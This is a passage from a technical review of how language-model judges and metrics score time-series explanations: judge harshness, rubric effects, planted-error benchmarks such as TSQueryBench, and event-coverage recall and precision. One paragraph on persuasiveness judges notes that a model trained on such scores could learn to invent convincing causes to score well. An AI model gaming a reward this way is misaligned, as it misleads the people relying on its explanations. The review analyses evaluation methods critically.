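Lukassen and colleagues do not report correlations between their criteria, which would help show how far the scores moved together. The averages count against a pure halo effect, because DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o scored almost the same for accuracy but were half a point apart on the other three criteria.

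The largest effect in Sunkavalli's study was the difference in how harshly judges scored. On essays scored out of 1,000 points, the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average, although all the judges correlated similarly with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Replacing a judge with a newer version shifted scores by up to 133 points. A helpfulness score of 4.3 from one pair of judges is therefore not comparable with a 4.3 from another pair, or from later versions of the same models.

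Sunkavalli also tested remedies for this. Calibrating a judge on 30 to 100 essays with human scores removed most of the correctable error, though judges still disagreed about particular essays. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five version changes. Averaging repeated scores made them more stable but no more accurate, and the same limit applies to G-Eval's 20 runs.

The wording of the rubric also affects the scores. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the order of the judges from lenient to harsh changed considerably in English (a rank correlation of 0.56) but little in Portuguese (0.89). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) investigates whether a rubric's text can suggest a verdict regardless of the response.

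A judge can also give nearly everything high marks. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a study of AI-written teaching material, all the systems scored close to the maximum on several criteria. The largest gap between systems was less than 7% of the scale, although in written comments teachers described clear differences in creativity and usefulness. The accuracy scores for electricity explanations are also close to the maximum, which leaves little room for one condition to outscore another.

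### Scoring against a reference answer

In *TIMETHINK*, Regmi, Pillai and colleagues (2026) used a simpler rubric. They trained a model to answer questions about time series, using only artificial series with known properties. To evaluate its descriptions, they gave a Qwen2.5-72B judge the question, a reference answer and the model's answer. The judge wrote a critique based on "physical significance and accuracy" and gave one score from 0 to 1 for the explanation's quality.

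A reader can't tell from a single score whether an explanation lost marks for a wrong figure, a missing event or muddled writing. The prompt also omits the series, so the judge can check an explanation only against the reference. If the reference mentions only the website's spike at hour 6 and the later fall, the judge can detect that an explanation wrongly puts the spike at hour 3, but it can't check a claim about hour 2.

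TimeThink scored 0.708 for its descriptions, compared with 0.587 for a version without reinforcement learning and 0.542 for a version of ChatTS, an earlier time-series model. All three build on a Qwen model, so a bias towards Qwen models would not obviously favour one of them. The other results also show little sign of such a bias, since a plain Qwen model scored 0.456 and a plain Mistral model 0.464. The table labels these figures as judge scores, but according to the appendix, they also include a separate measure of individual features.

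For multiple-choice questions, the judge first decides whether the model chose the right option. It then rates the reasoning from 0 to 1, "INDEPENDENT of correctness", for being clear, well structured and grounded in the series. This prompt has no separate field for the series either, so unless the question contains the values, the judge can only assess whether the reasoning sounds grounded. A fluent argument for the wrong answer could earn a high score, so the reasoning score is of little use without the verdict on correctness.

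Regmi and colleagues handle this better in their prompt for structured questions, such as ranking questions. They have the judge score the correctness of the answer separately from the explanation, and they tell it that a brief, correct answer can score well on correctness and badly on explanation. But all three of their scoring prompts give 0.85 as the explanation score in the sample output, which may draw the judge towards that number.

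### Readability, consistency and persuasiveness

Mundhra and colleagues divide quality differently in their work on explanations of financial and freight forecasts. They measure readability partly with the Gunning Fog index, a formula based on sentence length and the share of long words:

index = 0.4 × (words per sentence + 100 × complex words / all words)

They also remove key terms from the text and have a language model choose the missing words from several options. A high success rate suggests that the specialist vocabulary fits its context. Neither measure tests whether the text is true, and replacing 48 with 84 would not change the index.

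To test consistency, a language model breaks the explanation into claims and compares each one with a list of accepted principles. One principle is that a sustained rise in interest rates cannot cause share prices to rise, so the model would flag a claim that one did. This test catches some bad economic reasoning, but an explanation can agree with every principle and still describe the time series incorrectly.

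To compare persuasiveness, a judge reads two reports and chooses the more convincing one, or neither. The prompt defines a convincing report as one that is coherent, relevant and specific, and that refers to important data and outside factors. The researchers run each comparison in both orders. To check whether wording alone sways the judge, they also pair analysts' reports with paraphrases that have the same content, which the judge should usually call a tie. Testing whether the judge notices errors would require pairs with the same wording but different facts.

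The judge preferred reports by OpenAI's o3 to the analysts' reports in half of the comparisons and called the rest ties. Mundhra and colleagues acknowledge that there were only five o3 reports. A larger experiment with GPT-4o mini tested how additions to the writer's prompt affected the reports. The persuasiveness scale appears to be the share of comparisons won against analysts minus the share lost.

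| Added to the writer's prompt | Contradiction rate | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.087 | −0.72 |
| Summary of the time series | 0.065 | −0.54 |
| News | 0.086 | −0.60 |
| Example reports | 0.090 | −0.67 |
| All three | 0.066 | −0.54 |

A gain in persuasiveness is poor evidence that the reasoning has improved. Giving the writer a summary of the series improved both persuasiveness and consistency, but news made the reports more persuasive with almost no effect on contradictions, and example reports made them slightly more persuasive while contradictions rose a little. A gain in persuasiveness is even weaker evidence of faithfulness, which the contradiction rate doesn't measure.

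One of the generated reports is specific but wrong in two places. It is dated 29 November 2024, but gives Qualcomm's share price on 5 December as if that date had passed. The writer's prompt contained both past and predicted prices, so the report probably states a prediction as fact. It also describes a year-end target of 20,100 for the NASDAQ-100 index as about 3% above the current level, but 20,100 is 5.1% above the last weekly close it quotes, 19,127. Checking the report against a principle about interest rates would reveal neither mistake, and the persuasiveness prompt rewards precise figures like these.

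Rewarding persuasiveness can be compatible with faithfulness when the writer has good evidence and the judge can check it, but this judge compares reports without access to the series. Training the website operator's model with such a judge would encourage it to add "because a server had failed", since a cause makes the account more convincing whether or not there was a failure. Liu and colleagues warn of a related danger, that a model trained on a judge's scores may learn to score well instead of meeting the real criteria. Mundhra and colleagues propose this general kind of training as future work. A safer design would compare persuasiveness only among explanations that have passed a check against the data.

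## Testing model judges on explanations with planted errors

A judge's score is hard to check when nobody knows how good the explanation is, so researchers can write explanations whose correctness they know in advance. A correct explanation of the website's spike gives a rise from 21 requests to 48 at hour 6, or 129%. A researcher could change the 129% to 140%, move the spike to hour 3 or deny that there was a spike, then see whether the judge gives each version a lower score. The test shows only whether the judge catches the kinds of error that the researcher plants, and it works only if the wording doesn't reveal which explanations contain them.

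### Three explanations of one spike

TSQueryBench applies this design to time series. Sivalingam and colleagues generated 500 artificial series for ten types of question, such as whether a series contains a spike or a change in volatility. They planted the events themselves, so they know where each one is and how large it is. For each series, a set of rules produces three explanations. The correct explanation gives the true figures, the altered explanation changes them by up to 15%, and the wrong explanation misplaces the event or denies that it happened.

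One of the series climbs slowly to 16.17 at step 34, jumps to 89.20 at step 35, then immediately drops back. The question is whether there is an anomaly and, if so, when it happened and how large it was. The jump is an increase of (89.20 − 16.17) / 16.17, or about 452%.

| Explanation | Location | Size of the rise | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Step 35 | 451.51% | 2 |
| Altered | Step 35 | 470.4% | 1 |
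| Wrong | No significant anomaly, largest deviation around step 40 | 349.93% | 0 |

The correct and altered explanations also give a z-score, which is how many standard deviations the spike is from the series average. The true value is 4.02, but the altered explanation gives 3.45.

Each model performs three tasks with this material. In the writing task, it answers the question itself and a human annotator grades the answer. In the ranking task, it sees all three explanations and chooses the best. In the scoring task, it sees one explanation at a time and labels it 0, 1 or 2. A further task, listing every anomaly in a series, concerns coverage. The judge always receives the series and instructions to check every figure against it. On this example, Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, correctly wrote that the value rose by 451.6%, chose the correct explanation and labelled all three explanations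 correctly.

### Where the gap between judging and writing comes from

Over all 500 series, Qwen-3 8B wrote a correct explanation 38% of the time, but it ranked explanations correctly 84% of the time and scored them correctly 72% of the time. Based on such results for six models, Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models can reliably recognise correct explanations that they fail to write, which supports using them as judges.

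*LLM-as-a-Judge for Time Series Explanations* (Sivalingam, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's first version, which had 350 series, seven question types and three models. For Qwen-3 8B, the gap varied considerably with the question.

| Question type | Writing | Ranking | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Shift in the average | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Structural break | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
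| Seasonal drop | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Multi-metric consistency | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Relative extremum | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Change in volatility | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Qwen explained spikes and shifts in the average about as well as it judged explanations of them, and it explained structural breaks better than it judged explanations of them. Most of the overall gap between judging and explaining comes from relative extrema and volatility, which it almost never explained correctly.

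Qwen's writing accuracy fell from 0.64 in the first version to 0.38 in the current one. If the seven original question types carried over unchanged, the three new types could not have caused the whole fall, because Qwen would still have averaged 0.45 even if it had failed every new question. The series, the prompts or the grading probably changed as well. Stricter marking is hard to rule out because a single annotator graded the written explanations.

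### Allowing for guesswork

A model that guesses is right a third of the time in both ranking and scoring, but it almost never writes a correct explanation by luck. Adjusting for chance as Cohen's kappa does, with (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), considerably changes the results for the three models in the first version.

| Model | Writing | Ranking | Ranking, adjusted | Scoring | Scoring, adjusted |
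|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.08 |

Qwen ranks a little better than it writes and scores about as well. The other two models write better than they judge. (Gemma-2 could process only the shortest series, with 100 steps, so its figures are not strictly comparable.)

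In the current version, Qwen's adjusted accuracy is 0.76 for ranking and 0.58 for scoring, both well above its 0.38 for writing. The paper's conclusion therefore holds for Qwen, but not for models in general. LLaMA-3.1 8B scores explanations with an accuracy of 0.29 and Claude 3 Haiku with 0.35, both close to chance. These are small or old models, so the results may not apply to better ones.

More surprisingly, Sivalingam and colleagues found that the newer Gemma 4 31B wrote a correct explanation of simple spikes 98% of the time but chose the correct one only 50% of the time. DeepSeek scored 94% and 54%. With 50 series of each type, Gemma was right 49 times when writing and 25 times when choosing, so chance can't plausibly account for the gap. Both models can find a spike and calculate its size, but they evidently don't make full use of that ability when they rank explanations. They may regard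 "approximately 470%" as close enough to 452%. A judge that rejected the wrong explanation and then chose between the other two at random would be right 50% of the time.

Judges of mathematics can also fail to mark down errors they have found. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes cases in which a judge was too generous to a student's plausible solution, including two in which it had named the key error. The study attributes this more to how the judge awards marks than to how well it detects errors. A model's ability to answer a question is therefore an uncertain guide to how well it will judge other answers. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges seemed more accurate on questions they could answer themselves, but considered the pattern too weak to be conclusive.

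Ranking also gives the model information that it would have to find itself when writing an explanation. In one series, the standard deviation falls from about 7.17 to 3.25 around step 45. When Qwen wrote its own explanation, it put the change at step 34 and gave no standard deviations, so the annotator marked it wrong. When it ranked three candidate explanations, it chose the correct one. Sivalingam and colleagues present this as an illustration of their conclusion. But the correct and altered explanations both put the change at step 45, so Qwen didn't have to locate it and only had to prefer 7.17 and 3.25 to the altered figures, 7.0 and 3.7.

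### Clues in the wording

A judge could classify some of these explanations as correct or wrong without looking at the series. In the published examples for spikes, structural breaks and volatility, the wrong explanation always denies the event, usually in wordy and cautious language. The one for the spike begins "A comprehensive review of the series suggests no statistically significant anomaly", then reports a rise of about 350%, so a judge could reject it for contradicting itself. The question alone also indicates that there is probably an event.

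A judge that recognised every wrong explanation by its style and guessed between the other two would rank correctly half of the time. In scoring, it would label all the wrong explanations and half of the rest correctly, for an accuracy of 0.67. Qwen's ranking accuracy of 0.84 is far above the shortcut's 0.50, but its scoring accuracy of 0.72 is only slightly above 0.67. On volatility, the type that seemed to show the largest advantage for judging, its accuracy was 0.62 in ranking and 0.72 in scoring. With only 50 series, neither figure is clearly better than the shortcut's.

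A judge could also tell the correct explanation from the altered one by its wording and number formatting. The correct explanations follow fixed templates, and in the spike example only the correct one calls the anomaly "clear". In the volatility example, the correct figures have two decimal places and the altered ones have one. The same is true of the percentages in the spike example.

Sometimes the altered figures also contradict each other. In a structural break example, the altered explanation gives a rise in the average from 8.66 to 21.37 as "roughly 109.69%", but the correct figure for that rise is 147%. The figures in the correct explanation, 9.97 and 20.0, match its stated rise of about 101%. Noticing such contradictions is a useful skill in a judge, but a judge can do it from the text alone, without looking at the time series.

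Some altered figures have the opposite problem of being barely wrong. Most readers would accept 7.0 as a rounded version of 7.17, which is only 2% higher. If the changes are spread evenly between −15% and +15%, a third of them are smaller than 5%. A judge that reasonably ignored such small differences would be scored as missing errors.

A simple control would be to run the judge without the series, since any accuracy above chance would then have to come from the wording. In a related test, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LineupRL*, evaluated captions by asking a language model to identify which of four candidate series a caption described. Their simplest method made the three false candidates by shuffling, reversing or cutting up the true series. The model could then identify the true series without reading the caption 72.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Zhang and colleagues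 instead used other real series of the same length with a similar average, spread, minimum and maximum.

In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built this kind of control into their test of image captions, some of which describe charts. One model plants errors in a correct caption, and GPT-5.2 tries to find them without the image. The researchers remove every error it finds and plant new ones, using its findings as feedback. After two rounds, the share of planted words that GPT-5.2 could locate with the image had fallen from 0.75 to 0.53. For Qwen3-VL-8B, which was not used in the filtering, the share fell from 0.71 to 0.47. Many of the original errors were evidently easy to find from the text alone.

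### False alarms and missing evidence

A judge that marks every explanation as wrong will catch every planted error. To correct for this, researchers can show the judge each altered explanation and its correct original separately, then subtract the share of originals it flags from the share of altered explanations it flags. A judge that flags 80% of the altered explanations and 60% of the originals scores only 0.20.

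Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used this measure to test six open models as judges. The study is about medicine, not time series, but its design is among the most careful. Ghafouri started with 193 correct records of AI agents working with patients' health records and made 416 versions with one error each, such as a tenfold overdose, a skipped laboratory check or a misreported test result. Another 60 versions contained only harmless edits, such as an extra zero at the end of a decimal number, to check that judges weren't reacting to the editing itself.

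The table shows the results when Ghafouri asked the judges to check each step for errors. Each row adds something to what the judges saw in the row above.

| What the judge saw | Difference, errors that left the final answer unchanged | Difference, errors that changed the final answer | Correct records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
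| Data returned by the record system | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges given only the final answer could not tell correct records from faulty ones, and flagged more than half of the correct ones. Giving them the data made them much better at detecting errors and greatly reduced false alarms. For a time-series explanation, the equivalent evidence is the series itself, which some of the judges in the previous section never received.

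Seeing the agent's reasoning did not improve the judges' overall performance, and it made them worse at detecting misreported values, which were already the hardest errors to detect. The difference for those errors fell by 0.18. A confident account of the data may discourage the judge from checking it. Of the planted errors, misreported values are also the most similar to a wrong figure in an explanation. MedGemma, a version of Gemma for medical use, did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only judge to miss dangerous overdoses.

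### Stronger judges, omissions and real mistakes

Larger commercial models do well on many planted errors. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on answers to questions in subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. GPT-4o expanded each correct answer into a short explanation and wrote a flawed version with a false fact, a reversed argument, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. The judges chose between the two explanations, which were shown in both orders. To separate content from presentation, the researchers also made polished versions, and versions in which padding roughly doubled the flawed answer's length.

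Most judges exceeded 90% on most measures, where guessing would give 50%. Judges differed more on harder items. On 245 items that at least one judge had got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy (89.7%) but scored only 59.2% on omissions. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 70.5% on omissions despite a lower overall accuracy. Choosing items that judges got wrong exaggerates the judges' weaknesses, so Li and colleagues built another hard set of 139 items without using the judges' errors. On that set, the two judges best at noticing omissions were among the bottom three overall.

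Judges of radiology reports show a similar weakness. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) planted errors in reports and counted how many the judges found. The judges detected most of the false findings but undercounted missing findings whenever a report lacked more than one.

None of TSQueryBench's three explanations is accurate but incomplete. A judge could therefore do very well on the benchmark and still approve the explanation that reports the website's spike but omits the later fall. Testing for this would require series with several events, and explanations that leave out one event without changing anything else.

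Planted errors may also be easier to find than the mistakes that models make on their own. In DetailVerifyBench, people also corrected the real errors in captions by Gemini 3 Pro. The study then measured how well models located both kinds of error, using F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged words that were errors. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones. It may have scored lower on the real errors partly because they were its own, but GPT-5.4's score fell by about the same proportion, from 0.45 to 0.07.

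Wang and colleagues suggest that a planted error is a local change to a clean text, whereas a real mistake is tied to how the model wrote the caption. The models ranked similarly on both kinds of error, with a rank correlation of 0.86. If the same applies to time series, tests with planted errors are better for choosing between judges than for estimating how many mistakes a judge will miss. Chen and colleagues tested their judge more directly by comparing its verdicts on real outputs with a person's.

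### Numbers, plots and code

A judge can receive a series as a list of numbers, a plot or both. *BEDTime* (Sen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) compared numbers with plots by asking models whether a description matched a series. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4-mini, the best model tested.

| Series | Number of steps | Accuracy from numbers | Accuracy from a plot |
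|---|---|---|---|
| Stock prices | 12 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Newborns' heart rates | 300 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Artificial, TRUCE-Synthetic | 12 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Artificial, TaxoSynth | 24–150 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Artificial, SUSHI | 2,048 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The model was more accurate with the plot on all five datasets. It did much better on artificial series than on real ones, which is a reason for caution about TSQueryBench, whose data is all artificial. Some of that difference may arise because people wrote the descriptions of the real series, often loosely.

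BEDTime provides some further support for the idea that judging is easier than writing. When GPT-4o described the SUSHI series from numbers alone, human raters found that it identified the patterns correctly only 36% of the time. It recognised matching descriptions with an accuracy of 0.74, or 0.48 after adjusting for chance. When given a plot, it described the patterns correctly 89% of the time and recognised matching descriptions with an accuracy of 0.96, so the gap almost disappeared. But the false descriptions were the most dissimilar ones the researchers could find, and rejecting "a steady fall" for a rising series is far easier than rejecting 470% when the true figure is 452%.

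A plot is less suitable for checking exact values. Zhang and colleagues gave their verifier printed numbers because they expected a model's weak chart reading to add noise to its decisions. Zhou and colleagues found that captions changed little when they removed the plot from the captioning models' input. Printing the values on the plot clearly improved the maximum, minimum and average values the models gave. A judge of explanations like those in TSQueryBench would probably benefit from having both the plot to check shape and the numbers to check size.

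A judge could check a size more reliably by running code. One line of Python can calculate that a move from 16.17 to 89.20 is a rise of 452%, and another can find the standard deviations before and after step 45. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained judges to write code, run it and revise their reasoning based on the results. The gains can be large when code can determine the answer. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) reports an experiment in which judges had to tell correct Python programs from incorrect ones. Being able to run code raised a judge's agreement with the truth from below 42% to about 72%.

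None of these studies tested a judge that could run code on time-series explanations with planted errors. Such a judge would still have to decide which calculation each sentence calls for, and a model can misuse its tools. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) examined agents that use Python to answer questions about series. It lists, as one of their possible faults, giving figures found in neither the data nor the code's output. Fixed rules avoid that risk for the claims they cover. Ghafouri's best results came from combining model judges with a rule-based checker that had access to the full patient record. Together they detected 97% of the planted errors.

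## Counting the salient events an explanation covers

An evaluator needs a list of the events an explanation should mention in order to notice when one is missing. Measuring coverage then mostly involves matching the explanation's events to the list and counting the matches. Chang and colleagues list a similar measure, event-level F1, for systems that detect anomalies, but with explanations the evaluator must first find the events in the prose.

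### From a list of events to a score

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the salient events in the series. Record the type, time and size of each, and give it a weight for its importance.
2. Extract every event that the explanation mentions, with the same details.
3. Match the mentions to the listed events. A mention matches if it has the right type and if its time and size fall within set tolerances. Each event can match only one mention, and each mention only one event.
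4. Calculate recall, precision and F1.

The formulas are:

recall = total weight of matched events / total weight of listed events

precision = matched mentions / all mentions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of listed events that the explanation covers, weighted by importance. Precision is unweighted because a mention that matches no listed event has no weight. Gong and colleagues use recall similarly in TimeLitmus, for the evidence that an answer requires.

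The list for the website has two events: a spike at hour 6, when requests rose by 129%, and a lasting fall of 45% from hour 10. Suppose the tolerances are one hour for timing and a tenth of the event's size for magnitude. The inaccurate explanation describes the fall as a drop from 21 to 12, or 43%, which is close enough to match. The spike it describes doesn't match because it is three hours early and too large.

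| Explanation | Precision | Recall, equal weights | F1, equal weights | Recall, fall counts triple | F1, fall counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Inaccurate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Speculative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With equal weights, the incomplete explanation scores higher than the inaccurate one because it makes no false claims. An operator who mainly wants to know whether the site is healthy might give the fall three times the weight of the spike, which would put the inaccurate explanation ahead of the incomplete one. The speculative explanation gets a perfect score either way. The server failure it mentions is not an event in the series, so it isn't counted.

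### Content selection and the pyramid method

Researchers who generate text from data have long used scores of this kind. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) had models write reports of basketball games from tables of statistics. A separate system extracted facts from each report, such as how many points a player scored. One measure tested grounding by calculating the share of these facts that agreed with the table. Another, the content-selection score, compared the facts with those in a human-written report of the same game. Its precision falls if the model includes a true but minor statistic that the human left out, and its recall falls if the model omits an important one that the human included.

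One writer's choices are a weak standard, because another writer might have chosen differently. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) addressed this with the pyramid method. Annotators read several human summaries of the same material and identify the units of content in them. Each unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it.

Suppose four engineers summarise the website's traffic. All four mention the fall, three mention the spike and one mentions the steady start, so the weights are 4, 3 and 1. The incomplete explanation contains the steady start and the spike, for a total of 1 + 3 = 4. The best possible total for two units is 4 + 3 = 7, so its score is 4/7, or 0.57.

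An explanation that mentioned only the fall would score 4/4, because the original formula compares a text with the best possible text containing the same number of units. A later version instead uses the average number of units in the human summaries, which is two here. The fall alone then also scores 4/7, so this version is closer to recall.

Pyramid weights reflect what several people noticed, which is usually better evidence of importance than one researcher's opinion. But if three of the four engineers had overlooked the fall, its weight would have been only 1.

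### Who decides what is salient

With artificial series, the list of salient events can be the events planted in the data. But a planted event may not matter to any reader, and random noise can create features that nobody planned.

A statistical detector can list the events in real data, but only the kinds its rule can find. One common rule flags any value more than a set number of standard deviations from the average. The website's requests average 21.08, with a standard deviation of 9.12. The spike is 2.95 standard deviations above the average, and the low values from hour 10 are about one below it. A threshold of two would find the spike but miss the fall, and a threshold of three would miss both, partly because the spike inflates the standard deviation. A rule that compared the averages before and after each hour would find the fall.

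Experts can recognise events with practical consequences, such as a small dip that often precedes an outage, but they may disagree. CaTS-Bench uses the numbers in a reference caption as its list of salient events. Zhou and colleagues had people rewrite captions drafted by four language models. The rewriting changed much of the wording but fewer of the numbers. On average, 74% of the numbers that appeared in either version appeared in both, so the models' drafts partly determined which numbers counted as salient.

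*TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests the reasoning models give with their forecasts, left the choice of events almost entirely to a model. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web for events such as holidays and earnings reports, then wrote reference explanations. The researchers kept an explanation if the forecast based on it beat a simple baseline and a verifying agent found the explanation and forecast consistent. This tests whether the explanation as a whole was useful for forecasting, but it could still include events that made no difference.

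Gemini 3 Pro then compared other explanations with these references and scored them from 1 to 5 for domain relevance, forecasting correctness, event relevance, and consistency between the reasoning and the numbers. There is no separate score for completeness. Event relevance comes closest, but a score of 2 doesn't show which events were missing.

A low score may also reflect a lack of information, because the reference explanations drew on events from the forecast period, while the models under test had information only from before it. When Gemini 3 Pro explained forecasts of Apple's share price from the series alone, its event relevance averaged 1.80. When it could also look up past events and predict future ones, the average rose to 4.31.

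More events did not always help. For cloud-server workloads, the same change lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's event relevance from 3.43 to 2.08 and made its forecast error almost five times as large. Ahamed and colleagues suggest that internal processes drive these workloads, so outside news led the model to invent causes.

An explanation's recall can change with the question, because the question affects which events are salient. The incomplete explanation has a recall of 0.5 if the website's operator asks what happened and 1 if the operator asks when traffic peaked. If the operator asks whether traffic is back to normal, the only salient event is the fall, which the explanation omits, so its recall is 0.

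### Can a judge list the events itself?

A judge that isn't given a list of events has to find them itself. Sivalingam and colleagues tested this ability with 100 artificial series, each containing 1 to 10 anomalies. Models had to report each anomaly's position and percentage change. A position counted as correct if it was within two steps of the true one.

In the published example, Qwen-3 8B reported 11 anomalies in a series that had 9. It found all 9, giving a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.82 (9/11) and an F1 of 0.90. The two false positives were small fluctuations near the start of the series. The question didn't include a threshold for anomalies, so whether these were errors depends partly on the definition used.

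The table compares the models' averages on this task with how often they chose the correct explanation in the benchmark's ranking task.

| Model | F1 for listing anomalies | Correct number of anomalies | Correct explanation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.88 | 45% | 67% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.87 | 25% | 74% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 1% | 41% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.53 | 12% | 84% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.34 | 1% | 49% |
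| Gemma 3 12B | 0.28 | 0% | 56% |

This task measures detection, since the models had no explanation to assess. It still matters for judging coverage, because a judge can't identify an omitted event that it hasn't found itself. Qwen ranked first at choosing between explanations but fourth at listing anomalies. Success at rejecting false statements is therefore weak evidence that a judge will identify omissions.

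Reporting too many events causes the opposite error. If Qwen had scored an explanation that correctly described all nine anomalies against its own list of 11, it would have calculated a recall of 0.82 and counted two omissions.

Without a complete list of events, a judge might still detect that an explanation omits one large, obvious fall, even if it can't find every smaller event. But this becomes harder as series grow longer. Gemma 4's F1 dropped from 0.99 on series of 100 steps to 0.63 on series of 500. Giving the judge the list is safer, because it then only has to match the events to the explanation.

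### Scoring features instead of events

Regmi and colleagues check descriptions of artificial series against a fixed set of features. A model judge reads each description and fills in a form with five parts: trend, seasonality, noise, local events and physical explanation. For a local event, such as a spike or dip, it records its type, approximate position and amplitude. The judge leaves blank any part the description doesn't discuss. The researchers compare the completed form with the true features and calculate precision, recall and F1 for each part.

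With these separate scores, readers could see that a description covered trends well but omitted most of the spikes. However, Regmi and colleagues report the scores only as part of the overall description score, so readers can't tell whether TimeThink's higher score came from covering more events.

The judge is instructed to combine scattered remarks into a coherent account. This makes it less likely to count a spike twice because two sentences mention it, but the completed form may be clearer than the description itself. The form also has the same parts for every series, so leaving out a remark about noise could lower the recall, even though the website's operator probably wouldn't mind the omission.

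Zhou and colleagues used a looser check to study the effects of training. GPT-4o examined about 1,300 captions by Idefics 2, an open model, and recorded which kinds of content each one included. Some captions came from the original model and others from a version trained on captions by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average or similar measure | 14.0% | 95.5% |
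| Comparison | 6.5% | 95.6% |
| Peak | 55.5% | 84.7% |
| Direction of trend | 56.0% | 74.6% |
| Low point | 51.7% | 64.1% |

These percentages count all mentions, correct or not. Idefics 2 also appears to have learned from Gemini's captions which features to treat as salient. About 98% of Gemini's captions for the test series include an average or similar measure, and after training nearly all of Idefics 2's captions did too. Mentions of peaks and low points, which are closer to events, increased much less. A caption that reliably gives the average is of little use to an operator who needs to know about a sudden fall in traffic.

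### Events that are named but wrongly described

An explanation can identify the right part of a series and still misdescribe what happened there. In the MIT master's thesis *Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection and Explanation*, Cherkaoui (2025) tested for this kind of error by adding seven types of anomaly to normal satellite data from NASA. Cherkaoui had Mistral 7B, a small and now old model, try to detect and explain the anomalies, then used a model to judge whether each explanation matched the anomaly's type.

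When Mistral had to find the anomalies first, its explanations matched the true anomaly type between 9% and 17% of the time, depending on the set-up. When the prompt identified the anomalous values, the explanations matched 30.2% of the time. The table shows how well Mistral detected each type when it had to detect and explain anomalies together, and how often it named each type correctly when it was given the anomalous values.

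| Type of anomaly | F1 for detection | Type correct, values given |
|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 0.46 | 14% |
| Hybrid | 0.44 | 42% |
| Sudden spike | 0.17 | 48% |
| Outlier | 0.16 | 84% |
| Sudden drop | 0.10 | 20% |
| Gradual drift | 0.06 | 0% |
| Variance shift | 0.00 | 18% |

Mistral detected level shifts better than any other type of anomaly, but it rarely described them as level shifts, even when it had the locations of the anomalous values. A coverage score based only on position would not have revealed this weakness. The fall in the website's traffic is also a level shift, and an operator who read that it was a brief drop would wrongly expect traffic to recover.

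The differences between types are less certain than they look. "Outlier" is a reasonable word for almost any anomaly, which may explain the 84%. Cherkaoui defines outliers as isolated deviations, but they lasted 13 steps on average, about as long as the spikes and level shifts. The prompt gave each anomaly's values but not its position, so Mistral may have matched some of them to the wrong part of the series. The thesis also gives inconsistent totals for the dataset. It reports 53 anomalies of each of seven types, which would make 371, but states a total of 265.

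A count can also miss timing errors. The main numerical score in CaTS-Bench excludes dates. In one of its example captions, El Salvador's index of agricultural inputs peaks at 102.48 in 2018, but the real peak was in 2017. If the reference caption included the peak value, 102.48 would get full credit despite the wrong year.

One remedy is to report two recall scores, one for events the explanation mentions at all and one for events it describes correctly. The inaccurate explanation would score 1.0 and 0.5, and the gap would show that it misdescribed an event rather than omitted one.

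### Padding and double counting

Scoring explanations by recall alone rewards padding. An explanation that reported a change at every hour from 2 to 12 could cover both of the website's events, for a recall of 1. Only 2 of its 11 mentions would match, so its precision would be 0.18 and its F1 0.31. Model judges often rate long texts higher, so the same explanation might still get a good rating for helpfulness.

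Precision penalizes a true remark about a minor event as much as a false one. If an explanation mentions a real dip in requests from 22 to 21 at hour 5, its precision falls as much as if it had mentioned a second spike that never happened. An evaluator can tell the two apart by checking unmatched mentions against the series.

The numerical score in CaTS-Bench seems vulnerable to padding. Its recall is the share of the reference caption's figures that the model's caption includes, and its accuracy is how closely the matched figures agree. The score is a weighted harmonic mean of the two:

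score = 1 / (0.3/accuracy + 0.7/recall)

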